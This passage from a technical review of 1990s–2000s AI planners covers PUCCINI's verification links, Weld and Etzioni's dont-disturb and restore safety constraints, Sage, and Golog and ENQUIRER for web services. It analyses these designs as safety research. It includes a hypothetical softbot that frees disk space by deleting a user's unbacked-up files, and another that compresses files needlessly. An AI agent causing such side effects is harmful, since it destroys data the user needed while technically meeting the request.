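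The first two choices use ordinary causal links. When the link starts from an observation, such as the one `ls` makes, Golden calls it an observational link. For the third choice he introduces the verification link, which records that the planner is assuming a condition the agent must confirm by observation.

### How a verification link works

Let *A* be the action that relies on a condition *p*, and let *V* be the action whose observational effect *e* reveals whether *p* is true. Golden defines the commitment to check *p* by these four items, (*A*, *p*, *e*, *V*). An observational link would contain the same items, and the two kinds of link differ only in the order of the actions:

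- observational link: *V*, then *A*
- verification link: *A*, then *V*

The change to the planner is therefore small. When PUCCINI supports a secondary precondition with an observation, it omits the usual constraint that the observation must come first. The planner may settle the order later, even just before execution.

Two restrictions make the late check reliable. First, the agent must confirm the condition by observing it, because making it true afterwards would not help. If the softbot compresses everything in /papers and then moves aips.tex into the directory, the file is in the right place but still uncompressed. Second, the planner must protect the condition between *A* and *V*. If the softbot compressed the files, moved aips.tex into /papers and only then ran `ls`, the listing would seem to confirm an assumption that had been false. PUCCINI treats the move as a threat to the link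 and keeps it out of that interval.

As in XII, changes by other people can still mislead the softbot. If a colleague saves aips.tex in /papers between `compress` and `ls`, the softbot will wrongly conclude that the file is compressed.

### Looking up a user with finger

Some lookups need no verification link. To find Oren Etzioni's userid, the softbot can run `finger` with his last name, which it already has. The planner draws a causal link from *start* to the condition that his last name matches the search string, which establishes before execution that `finger` will report on him.

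Suppose the user asks who has the userid "map", and the softbot has no information about any such person. The planner can add `finger map`, but the effect it needs occurs only if somebody's first name, last name or userid is "map". The softbot cannot establish that the first or last name is "map", because it cannot identify the person, and that somebody has the userid "map" is what the user wants to find out.

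One workaround would be to add a made-up user with that userid to the softbot's database. The entry might be false, since the userid may not exist, and it would also lead the softbot to treat the question as already answered.

PUCCINI instead draws a verification link from `finger` to itself. The command reports the userid of anyone it finds, and this observation supports the condition that the report depends on. The softbot runs `finger map`. If the output lists a user with the userid `map`, the assumption was correct and the softbot also has the person's name. Golden notes that this reasoning depends on each user having at most one userid, a fact the planner has on record.

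Searching for aips.tex with `ls /papers` uses the same kind of self-link. If aips.tex is not in the listing, the softbot learns that its assumption was false and can look elsewhere.

### Printing with lpr and checking with lpq

The softbot sends a document to the printer with `lpr`, but this command returns no information about the print job. The softbot has to run `lpq`, which lists the jobs in the print queue, to find out whether the job exists and what its identifier is.

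Suppose the user asks for a colour printout of a document and a report on the status of the print job. A planner with knowledge preconditions could not include `lpr` in the plan until it knew that the job would reach the queue. No command can supply this fact in advance, because the job does not exist until `lpr` has run.

PUCCINI adds `lpr` because it creates a print job, and assumes the secondary precondition that the job will reach the queue. It then adds a verification link from `lpq`. The softbot sends the document, inspects the queue, and reports the status if it finds the job. The observation comes from a separate, later command, so the planner must be able to place it after the action that relies on it. Golden writes that this problem had "stumped the Softbot team since the very beginning".

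The check can still give the wrong answer. A short document may finish printing and leave the queue before `lpq` runs. The softbot would then conclude that `lpr` had failed and might send the document again. The verification link does not prevent this, because the printer, not the agent, removes the job from the queue.

### The ten-goal test

Verification links give the planner more ways to order its steps, so they could make the search longer. Sikorski (2003) raised this concern in *Look before you Leap*, a review for a University of Washington seminar, noting that the planner must decide what to assume as well as how to check it. Golden agreed that the number of possible plans would grow, but expected the number of successful plans to grow too. He also noted that a partial-order planner can leave the order of steps open without exploring every possible ordering.

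He tested this on ten goals that he considered representative of the softbot's work. They included finding web pages, phone numbers and files, and compiling, displaying, printing and compressing documents. He ran three versions of PUCCINI on a Sun SPARCstation 20:

- The full version could place an observation before or after the action that relied on it, and solved all ten goals.
- A version without flexible ordering could not check an assumption with a later action, but still allowed self-links such as the one for `finger map`. It solved eight.
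- A version with no verification links of any kind solved two.

Goal 5 was to display every web page to which both Dan Weld's and Oren Etzioni's homepages linked. The softbot had to find the two homepages, compare their links, and open each shared one in the Netscape browser. Goal 9 was the printing task with `lpr` and `lpq`. The results for these two goals and for goal 7, which Golden describes only in his dissertation, were as follows:

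| Goal | Version | Plans examined | Actions executed | Processor time (seconds) | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Full | 198 | 8 | 8.93 | 57.29 |
| 5 | No flexible ordering | 198 | 8 | 8.40 | 57.28 |
| 5 | No verification links | 181 | 8 | 9.60 | 82.03 |
| 7 | Full | 565 | 10 | 18.43 | 24.20 |
| 7 | No flexible ordering | 565 | 10 | 19.91 | 29.24 |
| 7 | No verification links | Not solved | | | |
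| 9 | Full | 321 | 4 | 5.14 | 8.57 |
| 9 | No flexible ordering | Not solved | | | |
| 9 | No verification links | Not solved | | | |

The full version and the version without flexible ordering examined the same number of plans on each of the eight goals that both could solve, so allowing later checks did not enlarge the search on these goals. The version with no verification links can be compared with the full version on only two goals. It examined 17 fewer plans on goal 5 and the same number on goal 8.

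The drop from ten solved goals to two overstates the benefit. Golden concedes that this comparison is "not entirely fair", because the programmers wrote the SADL descriptions of commands such as `ls` and `finger` assuming that self-links would be available. Without self-links, the planner could hardly use those commands. The drop from ten to eight is a better measure of what flexible ordering contributed, but it is a difference of only two goals.

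Golden reports that the softbot needed very little domain-specific search guidance and executed the minimum number of actions for each goal. Harder goals might have given a less favourable result, since Shaked and Weld later judged that PUCCINI needed such guidance and did not scale well. If the softbot really wasted no actions, few of its assumptions can have been false. The test therefore shows that PUCCINI could plan with assumptions, but it shows little about how PUCCINI recovered from wrong ones.

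### Comparison with XII

For a fairer test of verification links, Golden compared PUCCINI with XII, whose descriptions of commands did not depend on them. On the four goals that XII solved, out of the seven it attempted, the results were as follows:

| Goal | Plans examined, PUCCINI | Plans examined, XII | Actions executed, PUCCINI | Actions executed, XII | Processor seconds, PUCCINI | Processor seconds, XII |
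|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 721 | 187 | 6 | 8 | 19.72 | 11.99 |
| 7 | 565 | 3,619 | 10 | 11 | 18.43 | 539.59 |
| 10 | 797 | 792 | 6 | 6 | 14.04 | 65.92 |

Golden warns readers to take these figures "with a grain of salt", because the two planners used different descriptions of the same commands. The results also vary by goal. PUCCINI was about 29 times as fast as XII on goal 7, but slower on goal 4, where it examined almost four times as many plans as XII did. On goal 10 the two examined nearly the same number of plans, yet XII took almost five times as long, so the difference there must come from the work done on each plan.

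Only one of XII's three failures shows a need for verification links. XII could not express goals 1 and 2 because it did not support "initially" goals. It failed on goal 9 because it could not plan to run `lpr` and confirm the print job later, even though its programmers had designed its command descriptions to work around the missing links.

PUCCINI could not solve Goal 4 without flexible ordering, while XII solved it with no verification links. PUCCINI had to act first and check later because of how programmers had described its commands, not because the task required it.

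### Keeping assumptions out of the database

An agent that acts on assumptions could easily treat them as facts. PUCCINI guards against this with what Golden calls bookkeeping. The softbot does not store a result as a fact if it rests on an unverified assumption. It also does not run any step whose primary preconditions depend on such a result until it has checked the assumption.

In a constructed example, the softbot must compress aips.tex and mail it to a colleague. The plan contains `compress /papers/*`, `ls /papers` and a mail step whose primary precondition is that aips.tex is compressed. The planner assumes that the file is in /papers. It leaves the order of `compress` and `ls` open but requires the mail step to follow `ls`.

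If `compress` runs first, the softbot records whether aips.tex is compressed as "unknown". It then runs `ls`. If the listing includes aips.tex, the softbot changes "unknown" to "true" and sends the mail. If the file is missing, the mail step cannot run, and the planner has to find another way to achieve the goal. If `ls` runs first, the extra constraint is redundant but harmless.

The command that verifies an assumption may produce its observation only if another condition holds, one that the softbot has not yet confirmed. PUCCINI therefore makes the mail step wait for every action that supports its primary precondition, whether directly or through a chain of such dependencies.

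These rules preserve soundness in a modified sense. When PUCCINI reports success, the softbot has confirmed the assumptions on which the result depends, provided that the action descriptions are correct and nothing else has changed the relevant facts. PUCCINI does not guarantee in advance that a plan will work.

The safeguard covers only primary preconditions, which leaves a gap. Suppose the plan also includes `chmod g+r /papers/*.Z`, which makes every compressed file in the directory readable by its group. This command can run whether or not aips.tex is compressed, so compression of that file is only a secondary precondition of the effect the plan needs. The published rules would allow the softbot to compress all the files, change the permissions on all of them, and only then check whether aips.tex was ever in /papers.

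### Changes that remain after a failed check

The safeguard keeps false beliefs out of the database and holds back steps that need a confirmed result. It does not prevent or undo the first action's effects. How much this matters depends on the command.

If `finger map` finds nobody, the softbot has wasted one command and learned that its assumption was wrong. `lpr` creates a print job, and the softbot cannot undo a printed page, whatever `lpq` shows. If `compress /papers/*` runs and aips.tex is elsewhere, the softbot has compressed every other file in the directory unnecessarily.

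The softbot could decompress the files it has just compressed, but it may not know which ones they are. The user may have compressed other files in the directory earlier, and the softbot cannot tell the two groups apart if it did not list the directory first. Running `ls` before the command would have shown which files were already compressed and that aips.tex was missing. PUCCINI permits running `ls` first, but Golden describes no rule that would make the planner prefer that order when the action changes the world.

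Even if aips.tex had been in /papers, listing the directory's contents first would not have protected the other files, because `compress /papers/*` alters everything in the directory. To keep those files unchanged, a user would have to add a "hands-off" goal, or the planner would have to choose a command that compressed only aips.tex.

Golden recognises that acting first can be dangerous. He says that trying every combination is a bad idea if the safe has an alarm, and that an agent may need to find out the combination first. PUCCINI leaves the planner to decide when to gather information before acting.

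A programmer could describe the alarm as a conditional effect of dialling a wrong number. If the user had also asked for the alarm to stay silent, the planner could detect a conflict between that request and the dialling step, and resolve it by making sure the number was right. Golden does not discuss whether the planner could also meet this new condition with a verification link. If it could, the softbot would dial first and find out from the alarm that its number was wrong.

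PUCCINI also does not estimate how likely an assumption is to be true, so it cannot prefer an assumption that is probably true to a guess at one combination among thousands. Some planners of the period could. C-BURIDAN, which represented uncertainty with probabilities, could leave a condition unsupported if the desired effect was likely enough to occur anyway. But it tested candidate plans against a probability distribution over all possible worlds, and Golden calls the computation this requires "daunting".

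Pryor and Collins's contingent planner, Cassandra, marked the cause of an uncertain outcome only as unknown. Unlike PUCCINI, which uses `lpq` for this, it could not plan to check a specific condition afterwards. However, PUCCINI did not plan before acting for what to do if the check failed. Golden and his colleagues were working on a hybrid of interleaving and contingent planning.

### Copies and pipes in SADL

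A careful user would copy the files before trying a risky command. The softbot could not plan this precaution properly, because its action language had no good way to represent a file's contents. Golden (1999), in *Acting on information*, admits that the programmers never represented the copy command "cleanly or accurately". The language also could not represent Unix pipes, which pass one command's output to another, or `tar`, which combines many files into one archive.

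Copying is hard to describe because almost everything true of the original is also true of the copy. Planners normally assume that a fact stays the same unless an action changes it, but this rule applies only to existing objects. A copy is a new object, so a programmer would have to list every property that carries over. Golden proposed a new language, ADLIM, in which a single statement gives the new file all the properties of the old one except those that the action changes. A description of the compression program `gzip`, for example, would mention only that the output is compressed and has a new size.

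According to the same paper, SADL's description of `ls` combines the command with a wrapper, a program that interprets the output, as the function `ls-sense` did for XII. ADLIM describes only the command, whose effect is to output a line for each file in the directory. PUCCINI's checks therefore depend on the wrapper as well as on Unix. If the wrapper misreads a line of `lpq` output, the softbot may record a print job that does not exist, and it will then run the steps that were waiting for confirmation.

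SADL's limits were partly deliberate, because a more expressive language can make planning slower. *Robots, softbots, immobots* (Goldman and Baral, 1998) describes a 1997 workshop at which Golden discussed the compromises in designing a language for efficient planning with incomplete information. Another speaker, Murray Shanahan, then defended general-purpose, expressive languages over those designed for efficiency, which started a lively discussion.

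## Weld and Etzioni's safety constraints in a planner that is already acting

A softbot can do exactly what the user asked and still destroy files the user wanted to keep. Etzioni and Weld thought the softbot's ability to plan was its greatest danger, because a sound planner guarantees that a plan achieves the goal but does not limit the plan's side effects. To address this, *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), named after Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm humans, adds two kinds of constraint to a partial-order planner. A *dont-disturb* constraint specifies a condition that no action may violate. A *restore* constraint specifies a condition that the agent may violate temporarily but must re-establish by the end, unless the user's goal rules this out.

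Weld and Etzioni wrote both constraints for a planner that finishes its plan before the agent acts. They did not discuss early execution, so the consequences described here are inferences from their definitions.

### Freeing disk space without losing files

In Weld and Etzioni's main example, which they imagined, a user asks a softbot to bring disk usage below 90%. The softbot succeeds by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files that it has not copied to tape. The user could have prevented this with the constraint

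dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file)).

The symbol ∨ means "or", and the constraint applies to every *f*, so each file must either have a copy on tape or still exist on the disk.

Let *W*₀ describe the world when the agent receives the request, and let *W*ⱼ describe it after the agent's *j*th action. As before, a substitution *θ* replaces the variables with actual objects. A sequence of *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every *θ* and every *j* from 1 to *n*,

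if *W*₀ implies *Cθ*, then *W*ⱼ implies *Cθ*.

The agent must avoid new violations but doesn't have to repair existing ones. If a constraint requires a colleague's files to be unreadable and one of them was readable at the start, the agent can leave it readable.

The planner applies a test before it adds any action to the plan. Suppose it is considering `rm paper.tex`. A function called *violation* compares each effect of the action with the constraint and returns the circumstances in which the two conflict, here "paper.tex is not on tape". The planner then has four possible responses:

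| Response | When the planner can use it | Result for `rm paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Not available, because paper.tex exists |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under a condition that the planner can prevent | Not available, because `rm` always deletes the file |
| Evade | The planner can make sure the conflicting circumstances do not arise | Copy paper.tex to tape first |
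| Refuse | Always | Leave `rm` out and look for another way to free space |

If every way of freeing space would break the constraint, the agent must refuse the user's request.

The test takes time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the number of simple conditions in the constraint. Weld and Etzioni also considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, but a planner might then have to examine every plan to find the best one. Constraints have a further advantage for an agent that acts early, because it can test a single step before it has any finished plans to compare.

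### Stopping partway through a safe plan

The definition of dont-disturb covers the state after every action, so if a sequence of ten actions complies, its first three do too. An agent that obeys the constraint can therefore stop at any point without having violated it.

This also works when the rest of the plan is missing, as long as the agent executes only steps whose preconditions are true. The "evade" response adds a precondition to `rm`, that paper.tex is on tape, so the agent must back up the file before running the command. Under this constraint, the agent that deleted draft.tex before looking for a newer copy would have had to archive the file first, and the user could have recovered it.

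The constraint also protects the backup after the deletion. An ordinary causal link from the backup step to `rm` ends when `rm` runs, so nothing in the plan would prevent a later step from erasing the tape. The dont-disturb test would detect that step, because once paper.tex is gone from the disk, erasing the only remaining copy would violate the constraint.

An agent that never breaks the constraint may still fail to reach its goal. Suppose the disk holds 1,000 megabytes and is 95% full, and the agent finds two old files of 30 megabytes each. It archives and deletes the first, bringing usage down to 92%, but then the tape runs out of space. The constraint now rules out deleting the second file, and if the planner can find no other way to free space, the agent stops. The disk is still too full, and one of the user's files is now only on tape. If the planner had been given the tape's capacity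 and had finished its plan first, it would have rejected the request before the agent touched either file.

The constraint also does not protect anything the user has not mentioned. The agent can compress draft.ps before discovering that it must print the file, because the compressed version still counts as a file.

### Cleaning up after a plan that never finished

Some constraints would be too strict if they applied after every action. To search old mail, an agent may have to uncompress the files first, which dont-disturb(compressed(*f*)) would forbid. Weld and Etzioni recommend restore(compressed(*f*)) instead. A sequence of *n* actions satisfies restore(*C*) for a goal *G* if, for every *θ*,

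if *W*₀ implies *Cθ*, then either *W*ₙ implies *Cθ* or *G* implies that *Cθ* is false.

Only the final state, *W*ₙ, matters, so the agent can uncompress a mail file, search it and compress it again, even though the constraint is unmet while the file is uncompressed. If an error or an impatient user stops the agent after the search, the file stays uncompressed.

Weld and Etzioni's planning method makes an agent more likely to leave restore constraints unmet. The planner works in two phases. It first ignores the restore constraints and looks for a safe plan that achieves the user's goal. It then creates a cleanup goal for each condition that the plan's actions break, and extends the plan to meet those goals. An agent that interleaves planning and execution may run many commands before it has a complete plan for the main goal, and if it never finds one, the planner never starts the second phase.

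Even if the second phase begins, the planner may not find everything the agent has changed. IPEM and Rodney both removed executed actions from the plan, so a planner that searched only the current plan for messes would miss the ones the agent had already made. It would also miss changes made for an approach it later abandoned. It would need a separate log of every command the agent had run.

Weld and Etzioni also acknowledge that the first phase, which does not consider tidiness, may choose an action that leaves a mess nothing can clean up, even when another action would achieve the goal equally well without doing so. They suggest that a failure in the second phase could send the planner back to reconsider the first, though this might lead to an exhaustive search. Early execution makes the problem worse because the planner cannot go back and replace an action the agent has already executed.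 It can only give up on the cleanup goal and try the next one, as the method already does with any cleanup goal it cannot meet.

Weld and Etzioni report that the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, such as searching old mail files. Most software commands can be reversed, and they conjecture that a planner can usually handle cleanup goals one at a time and in any order. If so, the extra work grows only in proportion to the number of goals.

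This suggests a way to adapt restore to early execution. Whenever the agent runs a command that breaks a restore constraint, it could add the matching cleanup goal to a list and plan for everything on the list if it has to stop. It should not clean up after each command, because it might compress a mail file only to need it again a minute later. It should also save the list to disk so a crash does not erase the only record of what it has changed.

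### The state to compare against

Both definitions refer to *W*₀, the state of the world when the user made the request. A planner that interleaves planning and execution may not keep a record of this state. IPEM, for example, continuously updates its *start* step to match the present. After the agent uncompresses a mail file, *start* lists the file as uncompressed. A planner that used *start* as its reference would treat the file as if it had never been compressed, and would not create a cleanup goal. To enforce restore, the planner has to save a copy of the original facts.

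For dont-disturb, a reference state that moves forward does no harm. Suppose the planner compares each action with the state just before it:

if *W*ⱼ₋₁ implies *Cθ*, then *W*ⱼ implies *Cθ*.

Under this rule, a condition that was true at the start can't become false at any later step, so every sequence that passes also satisfies the original definition.

The step-by-step rule is stricter than the published definition, which is useful when other people are working on the same machine. Suppose a colleague saves notes.tex after the user has made the request. The published definition does not protect it, because notes.tex was neither a file nor on tape in the original state. The "disavow" response even allows the agent to delete it, because "notes.tex is not a file" was true in that state. The step-by-step rule protects notes.tex as soon as it appears in the agent's records. But it also protects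 the agent's own temporary files, which the agent would have to archive before deleting unless the user made an exception.

### A file that may or may not be on tape

The case of notes.tex breaks one of Weld and Etzioni's assumptions, that only the agent changes the world. They also assume that the agent starts with complete and correct information. In their closing list of open questions, they describe how to weaken these two assumptions as the most important. The question matters especially for XII, because it executes steps early precisely when information is missing.

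Suppose the agent knows that paper.tex is on the disk but not whether it is on tape. One way to extend the definition is to let *W*₀ and *W*ⱼ stand for what the agent knows, and to say that they imply a condition only if the agent can be sure of it. The definition then gives these answers for `rm`:

| Is the file on the disk? | Is it on tape? | May the agent delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
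| Yes | No | Only after copying it to tape |
| Yes | Unknown | Only after finding it on tape or copying it there |
| Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

The result in the third row is suitably cautious. The agent is sure that the constraint holds before the deletion, because the file exists, but it would not be sure afterwards, so it is not allowed to proceed.

The definition gives the wrong answer in the last row. If the agent does not know whether a file exists, it cannot be sure that the constraint held at the start, so the definition requires nothing. An agent that ran `rm /papers/*` without listing the directory would comply with the definition no matter which files it deleted.

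The planning method can be safer than the definition here, depending on how the planner treats missing facts. The planner may disavow a deletion only if the file was already absent at the start. A planner with an open-world model returns "unknown" for a file it has never seen, so it cannot disavow the deletion. It has to make sure that every file in /papers is on tape, which requires a complete list of the files. XII would get this list by running `ls -a`, so the safety constraint would itself make the agent check for files before deleting any. A planner that treats missing facts as false would conclude that there were no files to protect.

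Treating missing facts as false isn't always the dangerous choice. If the planner has no record of a backup for paper.tex and concludes that there is none, the worst result is an unnecessary copy. But suppose the constraint protects files that somebody is using:

dont-disturb(isa(*f*, file) ∨ ¬in.use(*f*)).

The symbol ¬ means "not". A planner that has no record of anyone using the file will now conclude that nobody is using it and allow the deletion. Assuming that unrecorded facts are false is therefore dangerous for this constraint, although it is safe for the other. The planner is cautious in both cases only if it explicitly marks such facts as "unknown".

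The *violation* function limits sensing by identifying which missing fact matters. For `rm paper.tex` it returns "paper.tex is not on tape", so the agent only has to check the tape. If the agent lists the whole tape once and records the list as complete, it can settle the question for every file. Weld and Etzioni foresee a worse problem for an agent that must also prevent other people from causing harm, since it might spend all its time looking for danger and neglect useful work.

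Even after checking the tape, the agent can delete data that has no backup. Another program may overwrite the tape between the check and the deletion, so the agent should check as late as possible. The copy on tape may also be older than the file on disk. The condition written.to.tape(*f*) does not distinguish between versions, so an agent could obey the constraint and still delete a week of the user's edits.

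### How far hands-off and initially goals fill the gap

Etzioni and Weld described these safety ideas in July 1994 as preliminary and not yet implemented. PUCCINI's action language, SADL, later included two kinds of goal that serve a similar purpose in a softbot with incomplete information.

UWL's "hands-off" goal forbids the agent from changing a fact. Like dont-disturb, it applies throughout the plan, so an agent that stops early has still obeyed it. It is also easier to follow when information is missing, because the agent can leave a fact alone without knowing whether it is true. However, it is less flexible. A hands-off goal covering the existence of every file would prevent the agent from deleting even those with a copy on tape, which might make it impossible to free disk space as requested.

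If the agent does not know whether a mail file was compressed at the start, the restore constraint does not require it to do anything, for the same reason that dont-disturb does not cover undiscovered files. Golden explains that a user can instead combine an "initially" goal with a "satisfy" goal for the same fact, so that the agent must find out the original value and restore it by the end. Changing the fact would hide its original value, so SADL requires the agent to check any fact covered by such a goal before changing it.

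Because the user states the "satisfy" goal at the start, the planner does not need a second phase to discover it. But the goal applies only to the end of the plan, so an agent that stops halfway can leave the mail file uncompressed. Golden mentions no ranking between such a goal and the rest of the request. If it could not do both, Weld and Etzioni's planner would give up tidiness to carry out an order, while PUCCINI would have to treat the whole request as a failure.

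Two of the ten goals in Golden's test required "initially". PUCCINI solved both, examining 53 plans for one and 40 for the other, and executed three actions for each. Golden's paper does not report whether either involved putting something back.

Early execution leaves a gap in the protection that both kinds of goal provide. In Golden's published algorithm, PUCCINI starts protecting a fact only when it takes the relevant goal off its list and adds a causal link from the *start* step. Since the main loop sets no order for planning and execution, the agent could delete a file before the planner had processed the hands-off goal meant to protect it. A programmer could prevent this by having the planner process all such goals before the agent runs its first command. Weld and Etzioni's test does not depend on goal order, because the planner applies it to every action before adding that action to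 the plan.

Neither kind of goal expresses the rule "delete only what is on tape". A programmer could add that rule to PUCCINI by making "the file is on tape" a precondition of `rm`. As a "satisfy" goal, the precondition would suit an agent with incomplete information, because the agent could meet it either by finding the file on the tape or by copying it there. But it would have to be a primary precondition, because PUCCINI may assume that an unlabelled secondary one is true and check it after acting. If the programmer attached the tape condition to the effect of `rm` as an unlabelled secondary precondition, the agent could delete paper.tex before reading the tape to find out whether a copy existed.

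## Running queries and simulating everything else in Sage and web-service planners

Safety constraints require a planner to check whether each command could do damage, but an agent that runs only queries while it plans can skip much of this checking. Sage, a planner from the mid-1990s, handled requests for information, so almost everything it ran was a query. Later planners for web services also had to book and buy things. They ran queries while planning but only simulated bookings and purchases until they had a complete sequence of actions.

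### Answering questions from distributed databases

Database query planners before Sage were designed for reliable, predictable local databases. *Planning, executing, sensing, and replanning for information gathering* (Knoblock, 1995) presents Sage, a planner designed for large networks, where several databases may hold the same information, connections fail, and new requests arrive while the agent is still working on old ones.

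In an invented example, a user asks where a certain ship can refuel. One database holds the depth of water the ship needs, another holds the depth of each port, and a third, with a copy at a second site, holds fuel stocks.

Sage could run actions in parallel, so the agent could look up the ship and the ports at the same time. It could also interleave sensing with planning to write more efficient queries. Once the agent finds that the ship needs 12 metres of water, it can query fuel stocks at only the deep ports. If the fuel database doesn't respond, the planner can replan and use the copy. If a second user then asks about warehouse space, the planner can take on the new goal before finishing the first.

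Knoblock describes planning and execution in Sage as simultaneous as well as interleaved, but Pryor and Collins reported that Sage executed steps only when no further planning was possible. Both descriptions could be right if Sage started its queries once it had no planning left to do, then planned again when a failure or a new goal came in.

All of this would be riskier in a file system, where parallel commands can interfere with each other and a command can fail partway through. Two queries cannot threaten each other's causal links, because neither changes a fact that the other needs. The agent can safely repeat a query that timed out, whereas PUCCINI's softbot risked printing a document twice if it repeated `lpr`. If the user withdraws a request, the answers already collected do no harm. By Genesereth and Nourbakhsh's subset argument, the agent also loses nothing if it runs a side-effect-free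 query before the plan is complete.

Wasted queries still take time and add load to other people's machines. The answers can also go out of date. If another ship takes the fuel an hour after the agent checks, the user may send their own ship to the wrong port, even though the query itself changed nothing.

*Integrating planning and execution for information gathering* (Knoblock, 1995) reports that Sage was in use for logistics planning and trauma care. *Building a planner for information gathering* (Knoblock, 1996) reports that a planner produced plans efficiently in tests on example queries that came with a set of transportation databases. The tests measured planning efficiency, so they provide little evidence of how well the agent coped with failures or new goals during execution.

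That planner processed queries for SIMS, a program that gives users access to many databases in one place. SIMS chooses sources by their content and availability, plans the operations and their order, and then reworks the plan to reduce its running time (Arens, Hsu and Knoblock, 1996, *Query processing in the SIMS information mediator*). A planner may have too many possible sources to make a good choice before it runs anything. *Information gathering plans with sensing actions* therefore proposes using information obtained at run time to reduce the number of sources the agent must query.

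### Calling information services while simulating purchases

McIlraith and Son (2001), in *Adapting Golog for Programming the Semantic Web*, divide web services into those that provide information, such as flight listings, and those that alter the world, such as flight booking. Their system combines both kinds to carry out a task such as "make the travel arrangements for my conference trip".

The agent doesn't plan such a task from scratch, because people already know roughly how to arrange a trip. A programmer writes the outline once in Golog, a programming language from the University of Toronto that can leave choices open. Each user then adds personal constraints. One example user, Marielle, will buy an air ticket only if the drive would take more than three hours, and she refuses to be away on certain dates. The interpreter, the program that runs the outline, tests these constraints before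 it considers an action, so it doesn't spend time on trips she would reject.

McIlraith and Son (2002), in *Adapting Golog for Composition of Semantic Web Services*, compare their "middle-ground" interpreter with two existing designs:

| Interpreter | Information services | World-altering services | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Runs each one when it reaches it | Runs each one when it reaches it | Cannot backtrack |
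| Offline | Plans a branch for each possible answer | Simulates them | Has to search many branches |
| Middle-ground | Runs each one when it reaches it | Simulates them until it has a complete sequence | Relies on answers that may go out of date |

They point out that people often shop this way. A traveller looks up real flight times on the web, but only imagines buying the tickets until the whole trip fits together.

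The program code enforces the split. For each information service, a programmer writes a rule that calls an outside program. The rule for `getDrivingTime`, for example, sends a request to Yahoo's directions service, and further code extracts the driving time from the reply. The action `buyAirTicket` has no such rule, so the interpreter cannot buy a ticket. It can only record in its model that Marielle owns one. This protects better than UWL's "observe" and "cause" labels, which did not stop the agent from running a command early.

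### A travel booking, step by step

Suppose Marielle has to attend a conference in another city. The details here are invented, but the interpreter works in this way:

1. It calls the map service, which reports a six-hour drive. This is more than three hours, so her constraint allows a flight.
2. It calls the flight service, which lists one flight on Monday evening and another on Tuesday morning. Both have seats.
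3. It simulates buying the Monday ticket. The airline receives no order.
4. It calls the hotel service, which has no room for Monday night but has rooms from Tuesday.
5. It backtracks, drops the simulated Monday ticket, and simulates buying the Tuesday ticket and booking a room from Tuesday.
6. It now has a complete sequence of changes: buy the Tuesday ticket, book the room, email the itinerary. It can show this sequence to Marielle for approval before running it.

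An online interpreter would have bought the Monday ticket at step 3 and then found that she had nowhere to sleep.

Running all the queries before any of the changes could in principle alter the result, because the interpreter found the plan with the two kinds of step mixed together. McIlraith and Son prove that it makes no difference under certain assumptions. Let **a** be the successful sequence, **s** its queries and **w** its world-altering steps, each in their original order. For every fact *F* in the model,

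*F* is true after **a** if and only if *F* is true after **s** followed by **w**.

For Marielle's trip, **a** consists of looking up the drive and the flights, buying the ticket, then looking up hotels, booking the room and sending the email. The theorem allows the agent to do all three lookups first and make the changes afterwards.

McIlraith and Son demonstrated a version of the system in August 2000. Its travel procedure covered a car or flight, a hotel and local transport, then emailed an itinerary and updated an online expense claim. The same procedure produced many different sequences for users with different constraints. The system called real information services but never ran world-altering ones, for "practical (and financial!) reasons". The demonstration therefore showed that the interpreter could find suitable sequences, but not how often those sequences would still work when the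 agent ran them.

### When a seat sells out before the purchase

The proof depends on what McIlraith and Son call the Invocation and Reasonable Persistence assumption. It has two parts:

- The agent can call every information service from the start. A service may need input that an earlier query supplies, but it must not require a change to the world first.
- Whatever the interpreter learns and relies on stays true. Neither the program's own steps nor anyone else's actions may change it before the plan runs.

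The services must also return correct answers. The outline itself must obtain every fact its choices depend on, and there must be at least one way to complete it.

McIlraith and Son consider persistence a reasonable assumption for flight schedules and shop merchandise, but not for stock prices. A flight schedule may stay the same for months, but the number of free seats can change in a minute. Suppose the last Tuesday seat sells after step 2. When the agent runs its finished sequence, the ticket purchase fails. The agent has bought nothing yet, so the interpreter can plan again with the new facts. If the sequence had booked the hotel first, Marielle might have to pay for a room she cannot use.

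A price change may be harder to notice than a sold-out flight. Trying to book a sold-out flight produces an error, but if the fare has doubled, the purchase may go through at the new price unless the agent sends a price limit with the order.

McIlraith and Son suggest two remedies: running the full sequence again, queries included, under a program that checks whether the answers are still the same, or writing conditional branches for facts that are unlikely to last. The first remedy works less well if the program keeps the original order. In Marielle's case, it would check the flight, buy the ticket and only then look at hotels again, so she would already own the ticket if the room had gone. Checking both the seat and the room before buying anything would be safer, though somebody could still take the room while the agent is paying for the flight.

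The second part of the assumption also excludes changes made by the program's own steps. Suppose the agent is booking for Marielle and a colleague, and only one seat is left. Marielle's ticket would take that seat, so the answer "a seat is available" would no longer be true for the colleague. The theorem does not cover this program, even if nobody else is booking.

### Planning on while the queries run

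ENQUIRER, from the University of Maryland, removes this last restriction. *Information Gathering During Planning for Web Service Composition* (Kuter, Sirin and colleagues, 2005) describes the system, which is based on the hierarchical planner SHOP2. A hierarchical planner starts with a task instead of a goal, and uses recipes called methods to split the task into smaller ones until each is a single action. SHOP2 chooses actions in the order the agent will run them, so it can simulate the state of the world before each one.

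The group had already translated descriptions of web services into SHOP2's methods and actions, but SHOP2 needed all the relevant facts before it started. Collecting every fact from the web first would be wasteful or impossible, and services may respond slowly or not at all. ENQUIRER sends queries as it plans and works on something else until the results arrive.

It keeps a list of unfinished plans. Each entry is a pair (*T*, *π*), where *T* contains the tasks still to do and *π* the actions chosen so far. In each round, ENQUIRER takes a pair from the list. If *T* is empty, *π* is a complete plan. Otherwise the planner picks a task that it can do next, finds a method or action for it, and passes the preconditions to a component called the Query Manager. There are three possible replies:

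- If the facts are available, the Query Manager returns values for the variables. The planner chooses one set of values and adds the extended plan to the list.
- If the services have not answered yet, it returns "wait". The planner puts the pair back on the list and can work on another.
- If the available information cannot satisfy the preconditions, it returns an empty answer, and the planner has to try another option.

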